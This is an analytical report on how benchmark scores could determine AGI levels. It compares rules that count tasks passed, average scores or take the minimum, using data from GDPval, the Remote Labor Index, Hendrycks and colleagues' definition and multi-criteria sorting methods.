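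GPT-5.2 has scores on both tests, so the two lists of tasks can be compared directly. It won or tied 71% of the time on *GDPval* at its highest reasoning setting, and passed 2.5% of *Remote Labor Index* projects at a medium setting. The difference in settings is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The claim that the model matches professionals at "most digital work" therefore holds for the tasks in *GDPval* but falls far short for the projects in *Remote Labor Index*.

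Brand and Burnham attributed the low scores partly to the length of the projects and partly to AI's weakness with images, video and sound. But in later results from the Center for AI Safety, models did no worse on projects that took people longer, which counts against length as an explanation. Current systems can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. This supports the readers who doubted that Ngo's t-AGI should group tasks by how long they take people.

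Weighting can change a system's score on the *Remote Labor Index* too. Scale AI also reports the dollar value of the projects a system completes. The projects cost $143,991 in total, and half of them cost $200 or less each. A system that completed only the cheaper half would finish 50% of the projects but at most $24,000 worth of work, or 17% of the total value.

The number of tasks counted can vary even within one benchmark. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a provisional score of 16.1%, based on 218 of the 240 projects. If the missing 22 count as failures, the score is 14.6%. IBTimes UK describes a similar mismatch on Agents' Last Exam, another work benchmark, where OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra's score on 122 tasks with Claude Fable 5.2's score on 113.

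ARC-AGI-3 tests a system in unfamiliar abstract environments that people can solve, rather than on office work, and scores how efficiently it learns to act there compared with humans. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness (the software that connects the model to the test) and 99.9% with one designed for OpenAI's models. Both scores came from the same tasks, but changing the harness arguably changed the system being tested. Burnell and colleagues would test a model together with its tools, and they accept that its apparent intelligence would then depend on the harness.

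The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, doesn't treat a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, because the test's closed and predictable puzzles lack the complexity of the real world. Todd lists some abilities that such a test leaves out. He judged that AI in early 2026 was worse than almost everyone at managing anything that lasts more than a couple of days, like organising a contractor to redecorate a bathroom, and at dealing with people trying to cheat it. Newer models may have caught up on some of these, but a puzzle score can't show whether they have.

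### Why these scores are not breadth results

None of these scores measures the share of tasks on which a system reaches a given percentile. *GDPval* compares the system's work on each task with one professional's work, so it can't show where the system ranks among all the people who do that task.

If each professional's work is a random draw from the work people in that occupation would produce, the rate of wins and ties estimates the pooled win rate, which is the system's average percentile. A system at the 74th percentile on every task would score 74%, as would one that beats everyone on 74% of tasks and nobody on the rest. With a 90th-percentile threshold (p = 90), the first system passes no tasks and the second passes 74% of them.

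An average does put limits on the share of tasks on which a system reaches a given percentile. Let s be the share on which it reaches the median. It can average at most 100 on those tasks and just under 50 on the others, so an average of 74 requires 100s + 50(1 − s) to be at least 74, which makes s at least 48%. If s is instead the share on which it reaches the 90th percentile (p = 90), those tasks contribute at least 90s to the average, so 90s can't exceed 74 and s is at most 82%.

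| Score, read as an average percentile | Share of tasks passed at p = 50 | Share of tasks passed at p = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro on *GDPval*) | 48% to 100% | 0% to 82% |
| 15.8% (Fable 5 on the *Remote Labor Index*) | 0% to 32% | 0% to 18% |

The score on *GDPval* thus doesn't settle whether Fable 5 meets the "most tasks" threshold at p = 50, because it could have reached that percentile on anywhere from just under half of the tasks to all of them. On the *Remote Labor Index*, Fable 5 fails the threshold, because it can have reached the median of comparable freelancers on at most about 32% of the projects.

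These limits assume random draws, which the real comparisons didn't use. *GDPval* recruited experienced professionals, and the freelancers in the *Remote Labor Index* had each worked at least 2,000 hours on Upwork and earned at least $23,000 there. The researchers also rejected projects whose quality was too low. A system would probably rank higher among everyone who does such work for a living than among these selected workers.

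ARC-AGI-3's score is further from a percentile because it depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a human baseline. Live Science reports that Astra was more efficient than that baseline on 96% of levels. This figure counts levels the way a "most tasks" threshold counts tasks, but it would be one of the AGI thresholds only if the baseline represented a known percentile of people.

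### When testers keep adding tasks

Any fixed list of tasks will eventually become a poor test, and *Levels of AGI* proposes a "living benchmark" to which new tasks can be added. However, testers have the most reason to add tasks they expect the system to fail. If a system passes 90 of 100 tasks and testers add 81 that it fails, it now passes 90 of 181, which is less than half. Since the number of possible tasks is unlimited and no system is perfect, determined testers could keep almost any system below almost any level.

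Some benchmarks already favor tasks that are hard for AI. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and its designers used language models to revise the tasks and make them harder for AI. Brand and Burnham, who review the benchmark, can't tell how far this made the tasks unlike ordinary work. The top score in February 2026 was 30%, which could mean that AI does 30% of such work well or that the designers removed much of the work it does well.

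People have also made the list easier for machines by removing physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Greasing a car and fighting require a body. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. A machine that could do only the other three tasks would pass 60% of Minsky's list, but 100% if the physical tasks were removed.

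The case for adding tasks is still strong because developers can train a system on a public list, deliberately or by accident. Its score is then weak evidence of how it performs on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private tasks and an independent auditor to check both the tasks and the results. The *Remote Labor Index* keeps 230 of its 240 projects private for the same reason.

A secret task list can still go out of date. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of *GDPval* tasks assume a current date that has since passed. One is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025, which became easier once a model could look up what had happened. Other tasks depend on web pages that can disappear, so scores can rise or fall even if nobody edits the tasks.

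Adding tasks is fairer if testers commit to a rule before they see any results. They could choose a source, such as records of paid work, and draw 100 new tasks from it at random every six months. They would have to keep every task, whether or not the system passed it. Giving the same tasks to older models and to a new sample of people would show whether a lower score came from a weaker system or harder tasks.

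Testers could keep looking for weaknesses, but each weakness would count only in proportion to how common that kind of task is. In the earlier example of a growing benchmark, a system passed 90 of 100 original tasks and six of 20 that testers had added, which lowered its share from 90% to 80%. If the kind of task they added makes up 2% of the work in question, the weighted share is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 30%, or 88.8%. The system still misses a 90% cut-off, but the new tasks lower its share by about one percentage point instead of ten.

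## How counting differs from averaging and from requiring every task

Once evaluators have chosen the comparison group and the tasks, the outcome of a counting rule depends on only one of a system's results. If the system must reach percentile p on at least a share q of n tasks, it has to pass at least k tasks, where k is q × n rounded up to a whole number. It therefore earns the level exactly when its k-th best result is at or above p.

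If the k-th best result reaches p, the k − 1 results ranked above it do too, so at least k results pass. If it falls short, only those k − 1 results can pass.

In the five-task example, the third-best result was 60 and the fourth-best was 55. With q at 60%, k is 3. With q at 61%, q × n is 3.05, so k becomes 4 and the deciding result drops from 60 to 55. Raising q further, to 80%, makes no difference. A rule over five tasks has only five possible settings, so defining "most" as 65% or 75% of them gives the same rule. Over 200 tasks, those two definitions differ by 20 tasks.

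### From the best result to the worst

A counting rule requires a system to reach the threshold on at least k of n tasks. At k = 1, the system can qualify on its best result alone, even if it fails every other task. At k = n, the weakest result decides, which is the minimum rule. Burnell and colleagues use that setting when they describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties. The "floor" in Google DeepMind's wording could be any result between the best and the weakest, depending on k.

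Requiring a system to reach a threshold on a bare majority of tasks is roughly the same as requiring its median result to reach that threshold. With an odd number of tasks, the two rules are identical, because six is a majority of 11 and the sixth-best of 11 results is the median. With ten tasks, a majority is also six, but the usual median is halfway between the fifth-best and sixth-best results, so the majority rule is slightly stricter. A "Competent" level with q just above 50% therefore requires the system's median result to be at least as good as the median person's.

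Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, have proposed a rule of this kind using ten very different tasks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that they would take success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Here k = 8, so a system can fail up to two tasks. Each task is pass-or-fail, so no percentile is involved.

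### Why counting is not a compromise

A rule that tolerates some failures can rank systems differently from both averaging and requiring every task. Suppose system A is at the 90th percentile on six tasks and at the 0th on four, and system B is at the 89th on all ten. A rule that requires the 90th percentile on most tasks passes A and fails B. But B has the higher average, 89 to 54, and its lowest score is 89 while A's is 0, so B would also do better under a rule that counts every task.

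| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54 | 89 |
| Minimum | 0 | 89 |
| Sixth-best result | 90 | 89 |
| Level under a majority rule | Expert | Competent |

A has a mean of 54 and a minimum of 0, while B has 89 for both, yet A earns the higher level. No weighted average of mean and minimum could produce that ranking, because A would score between 0 and 54 and B would score 89.

The example doesn't depend on B's near miss. If B were at the 60th percentile on all ten tasks, it would still have the higher mean and minimum, and A would still have the higher level. There would then be some case for ranking A higher, because it would be much better than B at six of the tasks. When B is at the 89th percentile, A leads by only one point on those six, and it's hard to think of a purpose for which A deserves the better label.

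Counting produces this result for two reasons. First, a high score on one task does not make up for failing another. If five of B's results rise from 89 to 99, its mean climbs to 94, but its sixth-best result is still 89, so it remains only Competent. Second, once a system has passed enough tasks, how far it falls short on the rest does not affect its level. A would earn the same level if its four failures were at the 89th percentile instead of the 0th.

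The allowance also has a sharp cutoff. If one of A's six good results falls to 89, A drops to Competent. If it falls to 0 instead, like the other four, A's sixth-best result is 0 and A drops below Competent, even though it is still at the 90th percentile on half of the tasks.

When a definition counts the tasks a system passes, a developer who wants the label does best to work on the failed tasks closest to the cut-off and ignore both the system's strongest abilities and the tasks it has little chance of passing. If the definition averages scores instead, a point gained on any task helps equally, and if it uses the lowest score, only the weakest ability is worth improving.

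A company that gives A six kinds of work and keeps employees on the other four doesn't care whether A is at the 0th or the 45th percentile on those four. The difference matters a great deal if A does all ten and nobody is checking. (A rule can also make certain tasks compulsory, which is a separate way of dealing with failures that matter too much.)

Real models have produced the same kind of reversal. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) lists four models' scores on 17 benchmarks, taken from Google's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro. The table summarizes them, using 50% and 75% as arbitrary pass marks.

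| Model | Mean | Minimum | Benchmarks at 50% or more | Benchmarks at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9% | 23.4% | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2% | 1.0% | 11 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 1.6% | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 0.5% | 12 | 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest mean and the lowest minimum of the four, but it passes more benchmarks at a 50% pass mark than GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. With q at 70%, a system needs 12 passes, so only the two Gemini models would reach the level. At a 75% pass mark, Gemini 2.5 Pro drops to last place because several of its scores are between 50% and 60% and no longer count as passes.

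### Why counts survive a change of scale

The main argument for counting, despite its many odd results, is that percentiles are ranks, so the distance between two of them has no fixed meaning.

Counting never uses those distances. If an evaluator converts every result and the cut-off to another scale that keeps the same order, the same results are still at or above the cut-off, so the count does not change.

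Unlike a count of tasks passed, an average depends on how far apart the scores are, so changing the scale can change which system ranks higher. For example, a system at the 50th and 99.9th percentiles on two tasks has a lower average percentile than a system at the 90th on both (about 75 versus 90). If the percentiles are converted to standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution, the first system has the higher average (about 1.55 versus 1.28).

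| Scale | Average of 50th and 99.9th | Average of 90th and 90th | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles | 74.95 | 90 | The even system |
| Standard deviations above the human average | 1.55 | 1.28 | The uneven system |
| Logarithmic levels | 1.65 | 1.00 | The uneven system |

The standard deviations assume a bell curve, and the logarithmic levels use the scale of Romero and colleagues with a base of 10. Converted back into percentiles, the uneven system's average is about the 75th if the evaluator averages percentiles, the 94th if they average standard deviations, and the 98th if they average logarithmic levels. At p = 90, the system therefore fails when percentiles are averaged and passes on the other two scales. Under the counting rule, it passes one task out of two on all three scales.

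Test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that whether a model meets a required average can depend on whether the evaluator averages scores or percentiles. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report that the model scored 145 on the verbal comprehension part of the WAIS-IV intelligence test, at the 99.9th percentile, and 81 on the perceptual reasoning part, at the 10th percentile. People average 100 on this scale, with a standard deviation of 15. The mean of the two scores is 113, which is at about the 81st percentile, while the mean of the two percentiles is 55. If the required average is the 75th percentile, the model passes when scores are averaged but fails when percentiles are.

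A score of zero makes the problem worse. System A's average percentile is 54, just above the human median. To average in standard deviations instead, the evaluator has to cap the 0th percentile, which is infinitely far below the mean. With the cap of three standard deviations that Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest, A's average is 0.43 standard deviations below the human mean, or about the 33rd percentile.

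Counting also has an advantage when tests use different units. An evaluator can count passes even if one test is scored in points, another in minutes and a third only as "better" or "worse" than the median person. To average the results, the evaluator would first have to put all three on a common scale.

However, the argument holds only if the cut-off moves with the scale. Switching the comparison group from all adults to professionals changes a system's percentile on each task but leaves the requirement at "the 50th", so the count of tasks that meet it can change as much as an average can.

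The argument also doesn't show that averaging percentiles is meaningless, because the average percentile equals the pooled win rate. Someone who cares about that rate has a reason to average percentiles rather than standard deviations. The argument is much stronger against averages whose scale nobody has justified.

### The rules applied to GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the proficiency of its thinking. It scores models on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading theory of human intelligence, with each ability worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 scored 57%, and the paper gives enough detail to compare counting, averaging and requiring every task on that one model.

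Multiplying each ability's points by ten gives its score as a percentage:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
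| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |

These scores measure GPT-5's performance against a fixed standard of proficiency. They are not percentiles, so a score of 40% could be above or below the median person's. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100% as the score of a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is a higher standard than an average graduate would meet. In the next table, a depth cut-off is a required score.

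| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 57% |
| Median | 25% | 50% |
| Sixth-best result (bare majority) | 20% | 40% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |
| Abilities at 40% or more | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Abilities at 50% or more | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Abilities at 90% or more | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Abilities at 100% | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

GPT-5 scores at least 50% on half of the abilities, so it passes if the rule requires "at least half" and fails if it requires "most". Its sixth-, seventh- and eighth-best scores are all 40%, so any q from 51% to 80% gives the same result. The depth cut-off matters far more, since raising it from 40% to 41% cuts the number of passes from eight to five.

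Each ability score is the sum of scores on smaller parts, so the parts can be counted instead. Hendrycks and colleagues' tables list 47 parts, and GPT-5 gets at least half of the points on 28 of them, or 60%. It reaches the 50% mark on a majority of the parts but not on a majority of the abilities. Speed accounts for ten of the 47 parts, over a fifth of the count, but only a tenth of the total score.

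Hendrycks and colleagues seem torn between two ways of combining the ability scores. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, which suggests the minimum rule, but their overall score is a mean. They warn that this score can mislead. For example, a system that scored 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

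The amnesiac system is an even harder case for counting. Because it scores zero on memory, it must score 100% on each of the other nine abilities to reach 90% overall. Its median is therefore 100%, and it passes nine of the ten abilities even at the highest possible depth cut-off. It would reach the top level under a counting rule with q at 90%. Only the minimum rule, or a counting rule with q above 90%, would exclude it.

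An average usually lets a high score on one ability make up for a low score on another, but this can't happen at 100%, the score Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI. No ability can score more than 100%, so the average reaches 100% only when all ten abilities do. At that threshold, the mean rule and the minimum rule are the same. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also interprets the definition as requiring parity across the full profile, and concludes that the uneven systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested don't pass. Marcus co-authored the Hendrycks definition, although his own ten-task test allows two failures.

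Averaging therefore lets strengths offset weaknesses only in scores below 100%, which people quote as progress toward AGI. It affects the claim that GPT-5 is "57% of the way" but not the claim that GPT-5 is not AGI under this definition.

GPT-5 is also well out of date. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, lists at least six later models that set a new record, from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In August 2026, the definition's website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September 2026, AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and found that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the proposed dimensions. The zero for long-term memory storage is for GPT-5, a 2025 model, and it is unclear whether current systems would still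 score zero.

### Fourati's measure

Fourati objects that an average lets a system look general while failing completely at something essential. He wants what he calls "coherent sufficiency", meaning consistently high competence with no crippling gap. Scoring a system by its weakest ability would enforce that, but he considers this too insensitive for practical use because the score rises only when that ability improves. His measure instead averages over a range of rules for combining scores, from lenient to strict.

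He builds these rules from the generalized mean. For scores s₁ to sₙ it is

M_r = ((s₁^r + s₂^r + … + sₙ^r) / n)^(1/r).

Fourati writes the exponent as p, but this report uses r because p already stands for the depth cut-off. M_r is the result of raising each score to the power r, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/r. With r = 1, this is the ordinary mean. Lower values of r give low scores more influence, and as r approaches minus infinity, M_r approaches the lowest score. At r = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so M_0 is defined as the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the n scores.

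Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary mean (r = 1) of 50. Their geometric mean (r = 0) is the square root of 900, or 30, and their harmonic mean (r = −1) is 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18. Two scores of 50 would give 50 at every r, so a mean that falls steeply as r decreases indicates uneven scores.

Fourati then computes M_r for every r from −1 to 1 and divides the area under the resulting curve by the width of the range, which gives the curve's average height. The table shows his published figures for the two GPT models next to the simple example. He used a version of the scores in which GPT-5 has 58% instead of 57%.

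| Exponent r | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 50 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 30 | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 22.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole range | 31.5 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24% almost entirely because of its zero for long-term memory storage. That zero keeps the curve near zero when r is negative, so half of the range contributes almost no area.

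The measure corrects the oddest results of the counting rule. With percentiles as scores, system B gets 89 and system A about 15. The amnesiac system with nine perfect scores gets about 38%.

The geometric and harmonic means are extremely sensitive to zeros. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny constant, 0.000001. The result depends on the constant's size relative to the other scores. On the current GPT-5 scores, the geometric mean is about 15% if the scores are written as fractions of 1 and about 10% if they run from 0 to 100. Fourati's formula defines the scores as running from 0 to 100, but his published figure of 16% matches the calculation with fractions.

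The integrated score is less affected by the choice of constant, but it changes greatly when a zero score rises even slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues grade in whole points and accept that different graders may reach different totals. If a generous grader gave GPT-5 one point out of ten for long-term memory storage, its mean would rise from 57% to 58%, while its integrated score would rise from about 23% to 48%. Fourati ran a similar simulation, raising that ability from 0% to 30%, and took the large gain as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest areas can greatly improve coherence. That may be true of memory, but the formula would produce the same jump for any ability that started at zero.

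A system that scores zero on a test may still have some of the ability, because an easier set of tasks might have given it 10%. Within auditory processing, GPT-5 got full marks for recognizing speech and nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. When Fourati applied the geometric mean inside that ability, its score fell from about 60% to almost zero. He concludes that even 24% is optimistic. One could equally conclude that the method is too harsh, since a system that transcribes speech well has some ability to process sound.

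Fourati supports his scores by comparing them with results on two difficult reasoning benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-5 Pro got about 18% and GPT-5 High about 10%, both closer to his 24% for GPT-5 than to 58%. His 7% for GPT-4 is close to its roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit and a benchmark's designers could remove either match by adding easier questions. Gemini 3 Pro's results do not match in this way. It gets an integrated score of 67% on the 17 benchmarks but only 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17.

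### What can be said for the plain average

The plain average requires no choice of constant or range of exponents and no special treatment of zeros. Improvement on any task also raises it. Fourati partly concedes these advantages. He calls the strictest settings "excessively punitive" because they reduce uneven but real progress to almost nothing, and he wants developers to report the plain average alongside his own score as a measure of breadth.

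A stricter scoring rule can make progress look larger. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives models a standard score and a tougher "Complete Answer" score on 615 questions. Judging by its name, the tougher score gives no credit for partial answers. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, the standard score rose 23 points, from 63.9% to 87.2%, while the "Complete Answer" score rose 34 points, from 13.2% to 47.6%. When models are close to the top of the lenient scale, the strict score has more room to rise. When systems still have several scores near zero, the average is easier to defend as a measure of progress.

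The strongest case for averaging is that abilities sometimes make up for each other. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers use a model's long context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, to get around its lack of long-term memory, and how they use search tools to compensate for unreliable recall. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality, because filling a context window takes a lot of computation and the window can't hold what a worker learns over days or weeks.

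For a task that takes an afternoon, a model may not need long-term memory because it can reread the whole conversation. But on a project that lasts a month, skill in mathematics or writing can't replace that memory, so an average that lets high scores in those skills offset a low memory score will overrate the system.

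## Adding weights, required tasks and graded breadth

A counting rule can overrate the same system because it ignores how important a failed task is and how badly the system failed it. Someone who still prefers counting to averaging can give some tasks more weight, make certain tasks required, or withhold a level when any result is extremely low. Each of these changes adds choices that the designer of a level must justify. Decision analysts, who study how to judge options on several criteria, had worked out rules of all three kinds before *Levels of AGI* appeared.

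### Weights and a qualification threshold

Majority-rule sorting, or MR-Sort, places options in ordered categories such as average, good and excellent. Each category above the lowest has a boundary profile, which lists a minimum result for each criterion. Each criterion also has a weight, which Belahcène, Labreuche and colleagues compare to voting power in *An efficient SAT formulation for learning multiple criteria non-compensatory sorting rules* (2017). An option reaches a category if the criteria on which it meets that category's minimums have a combined weight of at least λ, the qualification threshold. It goes into the highest category it reaches.

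Minoungou, Mousseau and colleagues (2021), in *Learning MR-Sort Models from Non-Monotone Data*, use weights that add up to 1. An option with results xᵢ then reaches a category with boundaries bᵢ when

(sum of the weights wᵢ for which xᵢ ≥ bᵢ) ≥ λ.

With equal weights, this is the counting rule, and λ is the breadth cut-off q. *Levels of AGI* therefore has the form of an MR-Sort rule with two parts missing. (The identification is this report's own.)

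| Part of MR-Sort | Counterpart in *Levels of AGI* |
|---|---|
| Ordered categories | The levels, from Emerging to Superhuman |
| Criteria | Cognitive tasks |
| Boundary profile | The same percentile on every task: 50, 90 or 99 |
| Weights | None given |
| Qualification threshold | "Most", with no number |

MR-Sort also allows a different boundary for each criterion. A designer could require the 50th percentile in drawing and the 99th in calculating drug doses, which a single depth cut-off doesn't allow.

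The choice of weights can change a system's level as much as changing p or q. The uneven system from the five-task example scores at the 95th, 92nd, 60th, 55th and 10th percentiles. With λ at 60%, it could be rated below Competent, Competent or Expert, depending on the weights.

| Weights of the five tasks, in that order | Weight passed at p = 50 | Weight passed at p = 90 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
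| 12.5%, 12.5%, 12.5%, 12.5%, 50% | 50% | 25% | Below Competent |
| 20% each | 80% | 40% | Competent |
| 35%, 35%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 90% | 70% | Expert |

Weights could be based on economic value, with the drawbacks already described. Equal weighting is also a choice, which Hendrycks and colleagues made to prioritize breadth.

Weights can also mislead readers about how much each task matters. Suppose three tasks have weights of 49%, 49% and 2%, and the threshold λ is 51%. Passing any two tasks meets the threshold, but passing only one does not, so the 2% task has as much influence on the result as either of the others.

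Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, advises against asking experts for weights directly, because the same weights mean different things in different models. People find it easier to say which category an example belongs in. A panel could label invented AI profiles "Competent" or "not Competent", and software could then search for a rule that fits the labels. The method of Belahcène and colleagues will find a rule of the general kind they study if one fits. With only a few labelled profiles, though, many rules will fit, and they may classify the next real system differently.

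### When the combination of tasks matters

Some reasonable requirements can't be expressed as weights. Belahcène and colleagues describe a journalist who rates cars on cost, acceleration, braking and road holding. To be good overall, a car must be at least good on cost or acceleration, and at least good on braking or road holding. Three of the cars each reach "good" on exactly two criteria, but only one of them is good overall.

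| Car | Cost | Acceleration | Braking | Road holding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Average | Average | Good | Excellent | Average |
| 3 | Excellent | Average | Average | Good | Good |
| 6 | Excellent | Good | Average | Average | Average |

No weights reproduce this. The weights for cost and road holding must add up to at least the threshold, and so must those for acceleration and braking, so the four weights total at least twice the threshold. But the weights for cost and acceleration must add up to less than the threshold, and so must those for braking and road holding, so the same four weights total less than twice the threshold.

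Non-compensatory sorting is the wider model that includes such rules. The designer declares which groups of criteria are sufficient. The only restriction is that adding a criterion to a sufficient group can't make it insufficient. An AGI level could, for example, require either mathematics or reasoning, and either language or social cognition.

The drawback is the number of decisions, since ten faculties form 1,024 possible groups. Suppose a panel thinks any eight faculties are enough. An interviewer who can't assume that the panel treats all faculties alike has to ask about all 45 groups of eight, since any of them might be an exception, and about all 120 groups of seven for the same reason. Establishing the rule therefore takes 165 questions. Ersek Uyanık identifies the number and difficulty of such questions as the main obstacle to using the method in practice.

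### Making a faculty compulsory

A simpler change is to keep the count and add a required task. For example, if a level requires a system to pass any eight of ten faculties, a system that fails only learning qualifies with nine passes. If learning must be among the eight, that system no longer qualifies, but a system that fails only attention and memory still does, with eight passes.

MR-Sort can express this rule with a weight of 25% for learning, 8⅓% for each of the other nine, and λ at 83⅓%. The system that fails only learning has 75% of the weight, which is too little. The one that fails attention and memory has exactly 83⅓%, which is enough. A task is compulsory if its weight is more than 1 − λ, because all the other tasks together can't reach the threshold. This can happen by accident, as in the table of weights above, where the task with half the weight is compulsory and that alone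 put the system below Competent.

Requiring a particular task would also change the result for GPT-5. With a pass mark of 40% on the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 fails only speed and long-term memory storage. It therefore meets a threshold of "any eight" but not one of "any eight including long-term memory storage".

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues ask whether a system must pass certain tasks, such as metacognitive ones, to reach some levels. They leave the question open, but elsewhere in the paper they call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality. If those abilities are prerequisites, a system without them shouldn't count as general, however many other tasks it passes.

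Their reasons for stressing metacognition support making it a requirement. Developers can't prepare a system for every possible use in advance, so a system that can't learn new skills can do only what they foresaw. To know when to ask for help, a system needs some awareness of its limits, including a good estimate of how well it is likely to do on a task. This awareness matters especially under a counting rule, which lets a system fail some tasks. The usual defence of allowing those failures is that people can do the tasks instead, but that only works if someone knows when the system can't do a task.

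The strongest practical objection to requiring specific faculties is that a level would then depend on abilities evaluators can't yet measure well. Learning and metacognition are two of the five faculties for which Burnell and colleagues found the largest gaps in available tests. Requirements also tend to multiply, since someone can argue that almost any faculty is essential. Under an "any eight of ten" rule, 56 patterns of passes and failures qualify. Requiring learning reduces this to 46, and requiring metacognition as well reduces it to 37. Requiring five faculties leaves 16 patterns, and requiring all ten leaves one, which is the minimum rule.

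The requirement can differ between levels. Non-compensatory sorting allows a different list of sufficient groups for each category, as long as any group sufficient for a higher category is also sufficient for the lower ones. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues suggest that AI may work well as a collaborator, an expert or an independent agent only if it has strong metacognitive abilities. They expect AI to become suitable as a collaborator at around the Competent level. Metacognition could therefore be optional for Emerging systems and compulsory from Competent upwards.

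Requiring metacognition might exclude many systems. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) reviews work arguing that developers of AI agents have largely neglected it. The paper itself proposes measuring metacognition as one part of a five-part diagnostic profile, rather than requiring it.

### Blocking a level after a very bad result

On a required task, a narrow miss counts the same as a complete failure, while a veto applies only to results far below the boundary. The ELECTRE TRI family of methods combines a weighted count with vetoes, and MR-Sort is a simplified version without the veto. As Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2021) explain in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, ELECTRE TRI requires an option to be at least as good as the boundary on a sufficiently important set of criteria and not unacceptably worse on any.

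In one example, a boundary profile has scores of 8, 7 and 5 on three equally weighted criteria, and the threshold λ is 0.6. An option with scores of 7, 6 and 2 is acceptable because its first two scores are close enough to the boundary to count in full, which gives it two thirds of the weight. An option with scores of 7, 6 and 1.5 is unacceptable, and would be even if its first two scores were raised to 10, because the veto from its third score is now strong enough to pull it below the threshold.

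A veto would correct the odd ranking of systems A and B in the earlier comparison of counting with averaging. A scored at the 90th percentile on six tasks and at the 0th on four, and counted as Expert. B scored at the 89th on all ten and counted only as Competent. If any result 40 or more percentile points below a level's boundary blocks that level, A's four zeros block both Expert and Competent, and B ranks higher. If A's four weak results were at the 55th percentile instead, they would be only 35 points below the Expert boundary, and A would still count as Expert.

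A veto defined as a distance between percentiles depends on the choice of scale, as an average does. Designers can avoid this by stating the veto as a second, lower cut-off. For example, an Expert system might have to reach the 90th percentile on most tasks and exceed the 50th on all of them. This combines a counting rule at one depth with a minimum rule at another, and still depends only on the order of results.

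### Two cut-offs in the measurement of poverty

Economists have met almost the same problem when deciding who is poor. A person may have a decent income but no schooling, or schooling but no clean water. In *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, Alkire and Foster (2008) proposed two kinds of cut-off. The first is set within each dimension and determines whether a person is deprived in it. The second, k, is set across dimensions and determines whether the person has enough deprivations to count as poor. It is a share of the dimensions, which can be weighted if some matter more.

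The method classes a person as poor when their share of deprivations is at least k, whereas a system earns an AI level when the share of tasks it passes is at least q. Because k applies to failures and q to passes, a low k corresponds to a high q. Under the union approach, any one deprivation makes a person poor, which corresponds to requiring a system to pass every task. Under the intersection approach, a person is poor only if deprived in every dimension, which corresponds to requiring a system to pass at least one task.

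Alkire, Foster and colleagues illustrate this in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis* with four people and four equally weighted dimensions: income, schooling, nutrition and sanitation. Person 1 has no deprivations. Person 2 has a low income and no improved sanitation, Person 3 is deprived in all four dimensions, and Person 4 has had only one year of schooling.

| Cut-off k | Who is poor | Equivalent AI rule for four tasks |
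|---|---|---|
| 25% (union) | Persons 2, 3 and 4 | Pass all four |
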